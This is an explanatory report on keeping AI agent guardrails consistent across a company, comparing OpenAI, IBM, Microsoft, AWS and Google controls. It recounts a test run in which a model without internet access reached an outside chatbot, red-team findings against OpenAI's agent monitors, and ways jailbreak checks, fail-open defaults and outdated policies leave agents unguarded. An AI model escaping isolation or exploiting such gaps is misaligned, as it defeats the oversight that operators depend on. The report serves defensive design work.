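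The model in the September run was supposed to have no internet access, a stricter rule than the one for many public-facing agents, whose job includes searching the web. But enforcement failed, first in the network and then in the automatic shutdown, and people were slow to step in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, described a procedure for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. If the alert in this run fell under that procedure, the run lasted about five times as long as it should have.

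OpenAI has since described a central system for halting research work, called the Control Room. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into the program. The delay arises because those servers briefly store recent permission checks. For research on the most advanced models, output also stops if the Control Room becomes unavailable.

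If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt, the September run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the model reached the chatbot, instead of more than two and a half hours after. A faster halt would not have stopped the model from sending its first question. OpenAI relies on isolation to prevent that. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training. OpenAI also has groups of its strongest models continually try to break through the isolation boundaries.

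In August OpenAI also acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported for the evaluation group METR that the July version of the monitoring system had a number of previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol.

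OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which gives any company a reason to leave out runs it thinks are harmless. A central rule requiring all runs to be monitored takes this choice away from individual teams, but somebody has to pay for the monitoring and check that it covers every run.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

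OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes between research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. The model is unfinished, a research project may involve thousands of agents at once, and training generates more actions than people could check one by one.

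Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for ordinary work outside the isolated environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. The table compares the main safeguards for staff use with those for public release, as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

| Safeguard | Staff use | Public release |
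|---|---|---|
| Tests beforehand | Alignment tests, including replays of staff coding sessions, and tests of how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, and outside testers for the most capable models |
| Filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | The same configuration as for the public | The standard configuration |
| Monitoring | All use of the most advanced models, with special attention to data leaks | Most uses |
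| Further checks | Automatic review of risky actions by the coding agent Codex, required as a rule | Investigations that combine evidence from several accounts |

The filters come closest to a shared minimum, since staff and the public get the same ones. Most of the differences in the other guardrails have a plausible reason. An agent with access to confidential messages and source code could leak them, so OpenAI pays special attention to where its internal agents send data. The public includes people who deliberately try to make a model do harm, and some of them spread their attempts over several accounts. If a customer-facing policy were copied unchanged to internal agents, it would leave out the automatic review of coding actions, and its investigations across accounts would probably be less useful among staff.

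The review before staff use can still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Staff use thus served as an extra test before public release, which is an argument for releasing internally first. But the test had real consequences, because a model that staff use can reach the company's own systems.

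The difference in safeguards was more deliberate in the July incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in that cybersecurity test ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full abilities. This was sensible, because when a model refuses to attack anything, testers learn little about how dangerous it would be if somebody got past its refusals. But it also meant that safety depended much more on isolating the models, and the isolation failed.

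A central policy that banned every reduction in safeguards would have ruled out the test and left OpenAI knowing less about its models before release. A better rule would let a team weaken one safeguard only after showing that another is strong enough to compensate. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring its strictest security for all cyber-related research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

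OpenAI's safety advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company lists outside testing as a step before public release, but not before staff use. This is a gap in scrutiny, given how much a model can access once staff start using it.

The staged reviews would only partly suit some other companies. At OpenAI, the same model often goes from researchers to staff and then to the public, so a problem missed at one review may be found at the next. The retailer's operations agent will never be released to customers, so the review before staff use is the only one it would get. If the retailer reviewed agents only before public release, it would examine the refund assistant but never the operations agent.

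## Shared rule sets that each team installs

OpenAI reviews a model at each stage of its release, but a company with dozens of agents may want a method that takes less work than reviewing each one. The simplest central policy is a set of rules that one team maintains and every other team adds to its agent. At the retailer, the refund assistant and the operations agent would then run the same checks, and the central team could change a rule for both by editing one file. But each team would still control whether its agent loaded that file.

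### OpenAI's policy package

*Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide by OpenAI and the company Altimetrik, builds such a package for an imaginary private equity firm. The firm's front-desk agent passes questions to three specialist agents. The rules are in a configuration file in a shared code repository. A developer installs the package with one command, loads the file, and replaces the agent's normal connection to the model with one that applies the rules. Calls through a normal connection skip the checks.

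The checks run in three stages:

1. Before the model call, one check blocks messages that contain any of ten kinds of identifier, such as card numbers and email addresses. Another looks for hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content.
2. Two further checks ask a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, whether the message is a jailbreak (an attempt to manipulate a model into breaking its rules) and whether it is unrelated to private equity.
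3. After the model responds, a final check blocks replies that contain identifiers.

The final check covers only eight of the ten kinds of identifier. It leaves out US social security numbers, so the package stops a user from typing one in but would not stop the agent from revealing one. It is also unclear when the second stage runs. The guide places it before the model call, while OpenAI's *Quickstart* for the underlying software describes it as running in parallel. Running in parallel saves time, but the model may already be working on a message that the check then rejects.

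OpenAI measures each check by its precision, the share of blocked messages that should have been blocked, and its recall, the share of bad messages it caught. On 21 labelled messages, every check scored 100% on both. An automated attack tool called Promptfoo then made 33 attempts to get past the rules, and all failed. Both tests were very small. Only three of the 21 messages should have triggered the check for harmful content, and OpenAI recommends at least 50 attempts per type of attack before real use.

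The jailbreak check did worse in a larger test. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports results for 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With gpt-4.1-mini, the check could catch 90% of the attacks with 96.8% precision, so it also blocked about 60 of the 2,000 harmless conversations, or 3%. At the setting that caught 95% of the attacks, precision fell to 50%, so the check blocked as many harmless conversations as attacks. The larger gpt-4.1 kept its precision at 99.9%, but its median time per check was 3.0 seconds, compared with 1.5 for gpt-4.1-mini. OpenAI used gpt-4.1 to generate the harmless conversations, so real customers' messages may be harder to classify.

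Part of the package's protection comes from the off-topic rule. When a test user asked the agent to explain its system prompts, the off-topic check blocked the request, although OpenAI had labelled the request a prompt injection. The rule suits this front-desk agent but would make a payroll agent at the same firm useless. The payroll team would have to rewrite or remove the rule, and OpenAI's test results would then no longer apply to the team's agent.

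In the example, OpenAI attaches the package to the front-desk agent but not to the three specialists. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. A specialist's reply to an investor's question would therefore skip the check for identifiers.

If a check cannot run, for instance because the configuration names a model that doesn't exist, the software fails open by default, meaning it treats the message as harmless and continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode. One misspelled model name in the shared file could disable a check in every agent that installed the update. Teams can choose a strict mode that raises an error instead.

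### IBM's CUGA policy system

OpenAI's example contains only text filters. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) describe a rule set that covers more of an agent's run. The rule set is part of CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. They object that companies often duplicate rules across many agents and rely on each model to follow them. CUGA keeps its policies in separate text files and divides them into five types.

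| Policy type | When it acts | What it does | Does it rely on the agent's model to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | Before the agent starts planning | Ends the run if the request matches a forbidden one | No |
| Playbook | During planning | Adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt | Yes |
| Tool Guide | Before the agent uses a tool | Adds instructions to the tool's description | Yes |
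| Tool Approval | After the agent generates code, before the code runs | Pauses for a person's approval if the code calls a sensitive tool | No |
| Output Formatter | Before the answer goes out | Replaces or restructures the answer | No |

Most of these policies take effect when a trigger matches, such as a keyword or a request with a similar meaning. Tool Approval instead scans the agent's generated code for the names of sensitive tools.

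In the healthcare demonstration, a user asks CUGA to find primary care doctors nearby. The request triggers a Playbook, and the agent first looks up the user's insurance coverage. It then uses a tool to convert "primary care" into 25, the code used in the provider database. Because a Tool Guide specifies that the search returns results in pages, the agent makes several calls and collects 14 doctors. CUGA limits the search to doctors in the insurer's network and presents them in a table. The policies here mostly help the agent do the job properly. Without the Tool Guide, it might have stopped after the first page and left out suitable doctors.

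In a second demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard blocks the request before it reaches the agent. The team then simulates an attacker who gets past the guard by rewording the request. The agent generates code to delete a database, but Tool Approval pauses the run before the code executes. Checking the agent's actions can therefore catch a dangerous request that a check on its wording missed. The example was staged, however, and doesn't show how often either check would fail. An administrator can also make approvals automatic, in which case the rule still applies but no person reviews the action.

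Shlomov and colleagues report that the policies raised the success rate of the model GPT-OSS-120B from 75% to 100% on 27 health-insurance tasks. On 26 back-office tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 28.5% to 66.2%, but it used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

These gains are weak evidence that the policies prevent harm. The team tested five policies in more detail on the back-office tasks. The paper's appendix lists four as Playbooks and one as a Tool Guide. All five gave the model better instructions, and none blocked anything. One was an instruction to divide a total by the number of job openings when a user asked for an average. The appendix also matches the policies to failures on the same 26 tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks.

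CUGA's policies are built into CUGA, so they would cover all the retailer's agents only if every team built on it. Geordie AI's *AI Agent Guardrails Explained* makes a similar point about platforms in general, noting that a guardrail from a coding agent does not transfer to an assistant in another company's software. The incompatibility is real, although Geordie AI sells a product to address it.

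### Policies in the model's context

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting company policies in the model's context, the text the model processes before it responds. A central team can keep these policies under version control and update them for many agents, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

In one example, an email assistant has rules against sending or changing emails and against processing any labelled "Confidential". The assistant summarises a week's mail and leaves out ten confidential messages. But the mail tool has already passed the model the contents of 1,337 emails, so the confidentiality rule works only if the model ignores text it has already received.

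Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the policies differently or follow them only in part, and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. So if the retailer gave both its agents the same policy text but ran the operations agent on a cheaper model, their guardrails could still be uneven. A2AS also includes behaviour certificates, which set permissions that the agent's code enforces. A read-only certificate would stop the email assistant from sending mail, whatever the model generated.

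A model that lacks the relevant facts can also break a rule it would otherwise follow. For example, it might refund an order under investigation, which the retailer forbids, because the order record doesn't mention investigations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examined failures of this type in 600 runs with five models. The models committed only some of the violations, but they also failed in some cases where the action was allowed.

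A second model can make an agent's compliance more reliable, though it can also make mistakes. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) added a verifier model that reads the same conversation as the agent and returns corrections. The share of airline customer-service tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the agent's model.

### How unevenness returns

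Stronger checks don't help an agent that never loads them. If a team doesn't install the package, its agent runs without the shared checks. If the team stays on an old version, its agent follows different rules from agents on the current one. If the team switches off a check, its agent is exempt from that check.

Outdated components are common in software generally. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), which analyses tens of thousands of applications, found that the median component was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. The lag was 295 days in services that teams deployed less than once a month, and 172 days in those they deployed daily. A company may press teams harder to install its own policy package than to install other updates. Still, an internal agent that works well might go months without a new release, and it would keep its old rules throughout.

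Each team controls the code that loads the rules, so it can easily switch off a check. OpenAI's guide demonstrates a tuning tool by copying the policy and raising two thresholds to 0.95 in a few lines of code, which makes the checks less sensitive. A team might understandably do the same to reduce false alarms. If the refund assistant had 10,000 harmless conversations a day and the jailbreak check wrongly blocked 3% of them, the assistant would turn away 300 customers a day.

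Suppose the retailer has ten agents, four public-facing and six internal. Version 1 of its package has a jailbreak threshold of 0.95, and version 2 lowers it to 0.90. In OpenAI's tuning test, this change raised the number of jailbreaks caught from six out of eight to all eight. If the retailer sent the same eight attacks to every agent and the check performed as it did for OpenAI, the results might look like this:

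| Agents | State of the package | Attacks the check blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 public-facing | Version 2 | 32 of 32 |
| 1 internal | Version 2 | 8 of 8 |
| 3 internal | Version 1 | 18 of 24 |
| 1 internal | Version 2, jailbreak check switched off | 0 of 8 |
| 1 internal | Not installed | 0 of 8 |

The check blocks every attack on the public-facing agents but only 26 of the 48 (54%) on the internal ones. The central team could still truthfully report that nine of the ten agents have the package. The test is tiny and the versions differ on only two attacks, so the exact percentages mean little. But the two agents with no working check account for 16 of the 22 misses. On these numbers, the retailer would gain more by finding those two than by upgrading the other three.

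The retailer could make its release system reject any agent that lacks the current version of the package. This would not affect an agent that a clerk runs from a laptop, or one that nobody has released since the rule changed. OpenAI recommends a register of all agents with their owners, purposes and risk levels, and the retailer could add the package version to each entry. It might still want to upgrade a few agents first and run two versions for a few days, since a faulty rule could otherwise disrupt all ten agents at once.

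### The case against identical rules

Identical rules might be the wrong goal even if every agent ran the latest version. Suppose the retailer's fraud team has an agent that reads scam emails. OpenAI's example package would block an email that contained a customer's phone number, and probably one that contained a threat or told an AI model to ignore its instructions, but the fraud team needs to read these emails. The package would also hamper the public refund assistant by blocking customers who typed in an email address to find an order.

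People in different roles are also allowed to see different information. Yu, in *One-size-fits-all AI guardrails do not work in the enterprise*, gives the example of a human resources manager and an analyst who can both open the same employee records and who both ask an AI assistant to summarise absences. Yu would give the manager an anonymised account of a rise in medical leave, including its main causes, and the analyst only the overall trend. This is a good argument for giving them different answers, but filtering the answer may be a poor way to do it. If the assistant reads the medical notes before the filter removes them, a filtering error exposes them to the analyst. A query that returned only totals would be safer.

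Rules can differ between agents without being weaker. The fraud agent reads scam emails that another agent would refuse, which exposes it to more planted instructions. The retailer should therefore limit what it can do after reading them, for example by giving it no tool for payments or outgoing email. OpenAI's guide recommends light controls for internal productivity tools that handle no sensitive data, and the strictest controls for uses that involve personal or financial data. Under that guidance, the operations agent would get the strictest controls even though no customer can talk to it.

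### A common core with recorded exceptions

A company can answer this objection by requiring a small core of rules for every agent and recording whatever each team adds or removes. For the fraud agent, the record might list the jailbreak check the team removed, the reason for removing it, the ban on payments that compensates for its absence, the manager who approved the exception, and the date the exception expires.

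One central system can also hold different rules for different roles. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a server, Skilder, that gives an agent the tools and limits of a role, such as first-line support, and refuses calls to tools outside the roles the agent has loaded. Skilder's developers tested six models on a simulation of its access controls, in which a user who had received ordinary support pressed the agent to delete some accounts. The models handled this safely in 58.3% of 60 runs when they had every tool available, and in all 60 when the session allowed only the support role. A setup with several specialist agents did equally well under the same restriction, so the benefit seems to come from restricting the role rather than from Skilder in particular.

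Whether a common core is enough depends on why the company wanted uniform rules. If it wanted to ensure that no agent lacked a basic protection by accident, written records of exceptions are not enough. In the ten-agent example, the records might reveal the disabled check, but they would not upgrade the three old versions or find the agent without the package. Each agent could report its version and active checks at startup. An agent without the package would report nothing, so the retailer would have to compare the reports with its register to find it.

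A company may also want to fix a problem once for all its agents. It cannot do this if the fraud team edits its own copy of version 1, because somebody then has to merge every later change by hand. The team could instead keep its additions and exceptions in a separate file, which the agent would apply on top of the newest core. The software would also have to prevent that file from weakening the core without approval, which is the purpose of a floor.

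An auditor could check one core rule set and a short list of exceptions more easily than ten separate policies. But if six of the ten agents had an exception to the jailbreak rule, it would hardly be a common rule any more, and the central team should either improve the check or remove it from the core.

Few of the rules in OpenAI's example would belong in the retailer's core, since the off-topic rule fits only one agent and the ban on email addresses would obstruct customer service. A rule that refunds may go only to a payment method on record would fit better, because no team has an obvious reason to break it. A package of text checks cannot enforce that rule, so the retailer would have to enforce it outside the agents, where it would not depend on each team installing it.

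## Microsoft's policy templates for approving agents

A shared package covers only the agents whose teams install it. Microsoft instead has an administrator choose the rules when approving an agent, but two administrators may give similar agents different controls. Microsoft's *Create and Apply Governance Templates for Agent Publishing and Activation* describes one agent that goes live with full access to the company's documents and no audit log, while another gets strict controls because a different person reviewed it. Microsoft warns that attackers look for the agents with weaker controls, which tend to have broader access to data and less monitoring. It gives no figures on how often this happens.

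Microsoft's remedy is a policy template that the administrator applies when approving an agent. Templates are part of Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents, which went on general sale on 1 May 2026. Miller (2025) describes the product as a set of features from other Microsoft services rather than a service of its own. Those services include Entra, which handles sign-in and permissions for people and programs; Purview, which covers audit and data protection; and Defender, which detects attacks. Templates also draw on SharePoint, which stores documents. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Administrators may have approved far fewer of them with a template.

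### From request to activation

Suppose a warehouse manager at the retailer wants to use an operations agent that is listed in the company's agent store. The request goes through four steps:

1. The manager opens the agent's page in the store and selects "Request".
2. An administrator reviews the agent's abilities, permissions and access to data in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where a company manages its Microsoft services. Only an AI Administrator or a Global Administrator can approve the request.
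3. The administrator activates the agent and picks a policy template from a dropdown menu, which lists Microsoft's default templates and any that the retailer has made.
4. The manager creates a working copy of the agent and gives it a name.

The terms are easy to confuse because Microsoft also uses "agent template" for the ready-made agent that the manager requests in step 1. The rules come from the policy template in step 3.

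Templates reduce the variation between administrators because one choice replaces a long series of settings. Microsoft says they eliminate it, but one administrator could still pick the default template for an agent while a colleague picked a stricter one for a similar agent. The retailer would need a rule about which template to use, or a policy that applies regardless of the template.

The approval process also suits internal agents better than public-facing ones. Microsoft describes publishing an agent as making it available to members of the organisation, so a website team might release a chatbot to customers without going through approval. If the team had built the refund assistant in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developers, using the admin center's "Block" button in an emergency would remove it only from Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chat assistant. Customers could presumably keep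 using it on the website.

### What a template contains

Every template starts with Microsoft's default policies, which administrators can't edit. Microsoft's *Agent templates* lists twelve. A company can add three types of custom policy from Entra: conditional access policies, access packages and custom security attributes. The table shows which of the main policies can stop an agent from doing something.

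| Policy | What it does | Can it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit (default) | Logs the agent's activities | No |
| Detection of sensitive information (default) | Finds sensitive data in exchanges with the agent | No |
| Compliance assessment (default) | Checks continuously for gaps in compliance | No |
| Identity protection (default) | Flags unusual activity that may mean an attacker controls the agent | Only if a conditional access policy acts on the warning |
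| Reports on SharePoint access (default) | Show which sites and files the agent can reach | No |
| Restrictions on SharePoint sites (default) | Limit the content the agent can find or use | Yes, once an administrator has set them up |
| Real-time protection (default) | Detects suspicious activity while the agent runs | Yes, if someone has set it to block |
| Conditional access (custom) | Decides whether the agent may get into a resource | Yes, if the policy is on |
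| Access package (custom) | Gives the agent a defined bundle of permissions | It limits what the agent can reach |
| Custom security attribute (custom) | Labels the agent so that other policies can target it | Not by itself |

Most of the default policies only record or report. Two agents approved under the default template would therefore have similar monitoring but could have very different powers. If the operations agent read every customer's file, the audit log would record this but not prevent it.

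Even a locked policy may be inactive. Microsoft switches some on automatically, while others need further configuration. For the SharePoint policies, an administrator must select the policy in the template, then create the report or apply the restriction in a separate SharePoint admin center. If nobody takes the second step, the template lists a restriction that isn't in force. These policies also require the customer to have a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Data protection also varies with the type of agent. Microsoft's *Decide where policies need agent-specific configuration*, a training unit for administrators, warns that if the application behind an agent does not support data loss prevention, no configuration will provide it.

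Someone has to create custom policies in Entra before they can go into a template. An AI Administrator can create and apply access packages but lacks the privileges for conditional access and needs an extra role for security attributes. The person who approves the operations agent may therefore depend on an identity specialist for the rules most likely to block it. This slows approval but also prevents an approver in a hurry from weakening those rules.

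None of these policies could enforce the retailer's 500-dollar refund ceiling. Conditional access can keep an agent out of the payment system, but it cannot limit the size of a refund once the agent has access. Microsoft acknowledges that Agent 365 does not control an agent's internal behaviour. The retailer would still have to enforce the ceiling in the application's code or at a gateway.

### Rules set at approval and rules checked at run time

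The administrator chooses a template once, but Entra checks conditional access policies repeatedly while the agent is in use. Before an agent can open a SharePoint file or call a protected tool, it needs an access token, a digital pass that Entra issues for one identity and one resource. Microsoft says Entra checks the relevant policies every time an agent needs a token issued or refreshed, then either grants the request or refuses it. If an administrator tightens a policy on Tuesday, an agent approved on Monday should come under the new version when it next needs a token.

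As of mid-2026, Microsoft's documentation said that an updated template applied only to new activations and left approved agents unchanged. Administrators also could not apply a template to an agent after approving it. Each edit could therefore leave older agents with weaker rules than newer ones, even though Microsoft staff presented templates as a way to reduce configuration drift.

One reason to leave approved agents alone is that a new rule might cut one off halfway through clearing a week's lost parcels, and the person who edited the template might not know that the agent existed. Microsoft handles this risk differently elsewhere. An agent in Teams, its workplace chat service, gets the company's default Teams policies when someone creates it, and administrators can change the assignment later. Conditional access has a report-only mode, much like Oathpost's observe mode, so administrators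 can see a policy's results before switching it on.

Conditional access also gives companies only coarse control over agents. According to Microsoft, Entra allows every token request from an agent by default, so nothing is blocked until a company writes a policy. For an agent that uses its own identity, the policy can only block access. Entra can ask an employee to confirm a suspicious login on a phone, but an agent running overnight has nobody to respond.

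Which policy applies depends on how the agent signs in, so the retailer's two agents may fall under different policies. When a clerk starts the operations agent and it works with the clerk's permissions, Entra issues the token for the clerk, so policies for staff apply instead of policies for agents. The refund assistant on the public website has no signed-in employee behind it and uses its own identity, so policies for agents apply. An administrator could give both agents the same template, including a conditional access policy for agents, and that policy would cover only the refund assistant. If the operations agent ran on a schedule under its own identity, the policy would cover it too.

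Some agents have their own user accounts, with a mailbox and a place in the staff directory. These accounts need a separate policy, because policies that target agent identities or all users do not cover them. Other agents bypass Entra by using an API key, a fixed code that a program presents to a service. An administrator can assign an Entra policy to such an agent, but Microsoft warns that it might not be enforced at run time and advises checking with the developer first.

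### Forty agents, then ten more

Suppose the retailer makes a template with Microsoft's twelve default policies and an access package for order records, and uses it to approve 40 agents. Security reviewers then recommend blocking any agent that Entra rates as high-risk. The retailer adds this rule to the template as a conditional access policy and approves 10 more agents.

Both groups have the default policies and the access package, but only the later ten have the template with the new block, and it doesn't work for all of them. In the table, each agent signs in only one way, though a real agent may use more than one.

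| How the agent signs in | First 40 | Next 10 | Blocked if high-risk, after the template edit | Blocked if high-risk, after a policy for all agent identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its own identity | 24 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| On behalf of an employee | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| With its own user account | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With an API key | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 6 | 30 |

After the edit, the block would apply to only six of the retailer's 50 agents, even though all ten new ones have the stricter template.

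The quickest way to apply the rule to most of the first 40 agents is to write it in Entra for all agent identities. Microsoft's instructions are to include all agent identities and all resources, set the risk level to high, and select "Block". The retailer would start in report-only mode and switch the policy on once the results looked right. The block would then cover 30 agents, regardless of when they were approved. A policy with this scope appears automatically in the admin center, where an administrator cannot override it, so it sets a minimum for later approvals even if two administrators choose different templates.

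A second policy for agents' user accounts would cover two more. For the 15 agents that act on behalf of employees, the retailer would have to rely on its policies for those employees. The three with API keys would not be covered until their developers changed how the agents sign in. Any old agents among the first 40 might have a further problem. 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365*, a page on an independent site, says that Copilot Studio agents built before the product's general release have to be rebuilt or republished to receive an Entra identity. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code.

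The retailer could be stricter and block every agent except those on an approved list, leaving the first 40 off until somebody had reviewed them again. Doing this all at once would block those that use their own identity from everything Entra protects, so working in batches would be safer. Instead of listing agents one by one, an administrator could label them with a security attribute, such as "handles refunds", and write a policy for that label. Entra would apply the policy to every agent identity with the label, including ones added later.

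These methods work for rules that block. A tighter access package would take more effort, because it grants permissions without cancelling those an agent already has from elsewhere. Somebody would probably have to give each of the 40 agents the new package and remove the old access. Expiry dates would help. In the comments on an event page posted by Perina (2026), Leandro Iwase of Microsoft says that access packages applied at onboarding define when an agent's access expires. If the retailer had put a 90-day limit in the original package, it would have had a set time to reconsider each agent's permissions.

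Sending the agents through approval again would be harder. As of June 2026, Microsoft's bulk rules could install Microsoft's own agents and reassign agents whose owners had left, but could not apply a template. The actions for individual agents did not include reapplying one either. An administrator might be able to delete an agent and have its team submit it as new, but deleting an agent made with Agent Builder, a simple tool for employees, also permanently removes its files.

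### Changes since mid-2026

Microsoft has since narrowed the identity gap. In November 2026 it announced that agents from connected outside platforms, including Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, would automatically receive an Entra identity, with the rollout due to finish in December. Companies could then apply supported conditional access policies to these agents and revoke their access. But the identity matters only where the agent signs in with it, so an agent that gets into the payment system with an API key would still bypass the policies.

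It is less clear whether editing a template still leaves already approved agents unchanged. Microsoft revises Agent 365 often, so the retailer should test an edit on one approved agent before relying on the mid-2026 documentation.

Policy templates require an Agent 365 licence, while basic approval and blocking do not, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026). Entra Diff's *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in August Microsoft also began requiring the licence for conditional access policies on agents. To save money, a company might buy licences only for the agents it worries about most. If those were its customer-facing agents, the new controls would widen the gap between their guardrails and those on its internal agents.

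Microsoft also warned customers that any Agent 365 real-time protection rules set to "Block" would stop blocking on 1 July 2026. To resume blocking, administrators had to recreate the rules in a new part of the Defender portal, which became available that same day. Even a company that prepared well could therefore have had a short gap in blocking while its approved agents kept the same template, and a company that missed the notice could have had a long gap.

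A company is more likely to miss such a change when different people manage each part of the system. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026), published in November, still divides the work among several administrators with separate consoles. One manages the environments where employees build agents, another manages identity and access, and a compliance and data security team manages data protection. At the retailer, the administrator who approved the operations agent might never open the Defender portal, and the security team that uses the portal might not know which agents relied on the block.

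## Organisation-wide content filters at Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google let a central team attach a filter to the requests that agents send to models. Because every agent relies on a model, the filter can cover agents of any age, including those whose teams never installed a shared package. Microsoft's policy templates, by contrast, take effect when an administrator approves an agent, which can leave older agents with older rules. Amazon's filter is part of Bedrock, the AWS service for using models from several companies. Google's is called Model Armor. Both filters mainly check text, but they differ in whether a team can weaken the central setting.

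### From a guardrail version to a company-wide policy

In Amazon Bedrock, a "guardrail" is a named set of filters. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists filters for harmful content (such as hate and violence), prompt attacks, topics and words that the customer bans, personal information, and replies that the source material does not support.

A large company often has many AWS accounts, for instance one per team, which it groups into organisational units under a management account. In April 2026 AWS made it generally possible to enforce one guardrail across all of them. Going by AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* and the related documentation, the retailer's central team would take five steps:

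1. Create a guardrail in the management account and save it as a numbered version. Nobody can change the settings of that version afterwards.
2. Give the other accounts permission to use the guardrail.
3. Turn on Bedrock policies in AWS Organizations, the service that manages the company's accounts, and write a short policy that names the guardrail and its version.
4. Attach the policy to the whole organisation, to a unit or to one account. Every account below that point inherits it.
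5. Send a test request from one of those accounts and check that the response lists the enforced guardrail.

To tighten a filter later, the central team would create version 2 and edit the policy to name it. The change would then apply to every agent, old or new, in the accounts under the policy. A filter's behaviour can also change without a new version. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS periodically updates the models behind the filters, and customers receive these updates automatically. The same version might block a message in March that it had allowed in January.

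Teams can add their own filters. An account's administrator can enforce a second guardrail on everything in that account, and a developer can specify a third in an individual request.

### Templates and floors in Model Armor

Google groups a customer's resources into projects, and projects into folders under an organisation. A Model Armor template is a set of filter settings that belongs to one project. It can cover harmful content, malicious links, sensitive data, and prompt injection or jailbreaks. For some filters, it also sets the minimum confidence at which Model Armor reports a match. The strictest setting, "low and above", acts on even weak signs of an attack, while "high" acts only on strong ones.

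Floor settings are meant to set the minimum level of filtering. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes two functions. First, when a developer creates or changes a template, Model Armor compares it with the floor and rejects it if it is less strict. This check does not involve customer messages. Second, Model Armor screens live traffic, checking each prompt before it reaches Google's Gemini model and each response before it reaches the application.

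A floor set for an organisation or folder only checks templates. The retailer has to configure live screening separately in each project. It could therefore set a strict floor for the whole organisation and still screen no messages, if live screening was off in every project and no agent used a template.

A template can also be weaker than the floor if it was created before the floor was set. Model Armor reports such templates as high-severity findings, but only to customers with the Premium or Enterprise tier of Google's Security Command Center, and somebody would then have to correct the template. Since October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, a custom organisation policy can also require certain filters in all new or updated templates. This should help with future templates, but it doesn't screen requests that use no template.

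### Which setting wins

The difference between the two companies is easiest to see for a single filter. Let 0 mean that the filter is off, and let higher numbers mean stricter settings. On Bedrock, let *o*, *a* and *r* be the settings in the organisation's guardrail, the account's guardrail and the guardrail named in the request. The effective setting *E* is then:

*E* = max(*o*, *a*, *r*)

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) says that when several guardrails apply, Bedrock enforces their union. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a guide from the preview period, adds that the most restrictive control takes precedence. A team can therefore make the filter stricter but not weaker.

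On Google, let *o*, *d* and *p* be the floors of the organisation, the folder and the project. The project's effective floor *F* is:

- *p*, if the project sets its own floor
- 0, if the project disables the inherited floor
- *d*, if the project inherits and its folder has a floor
- *o*, if the project inherits and its folder has none

If a live request names a template, Model Armor uses the template's settings and ignores the floor. Otherwise it uses the floor, provided the project has turned on live screening. The template should be at least as strict as the floor, because Model Armor checked it when somebody last saved it, but that may have been before the floor existed. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one case in which the strictest result does apply. If a floor and the platform's own safety filters both cover a request, both run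 and the more restrictive outcome counts.

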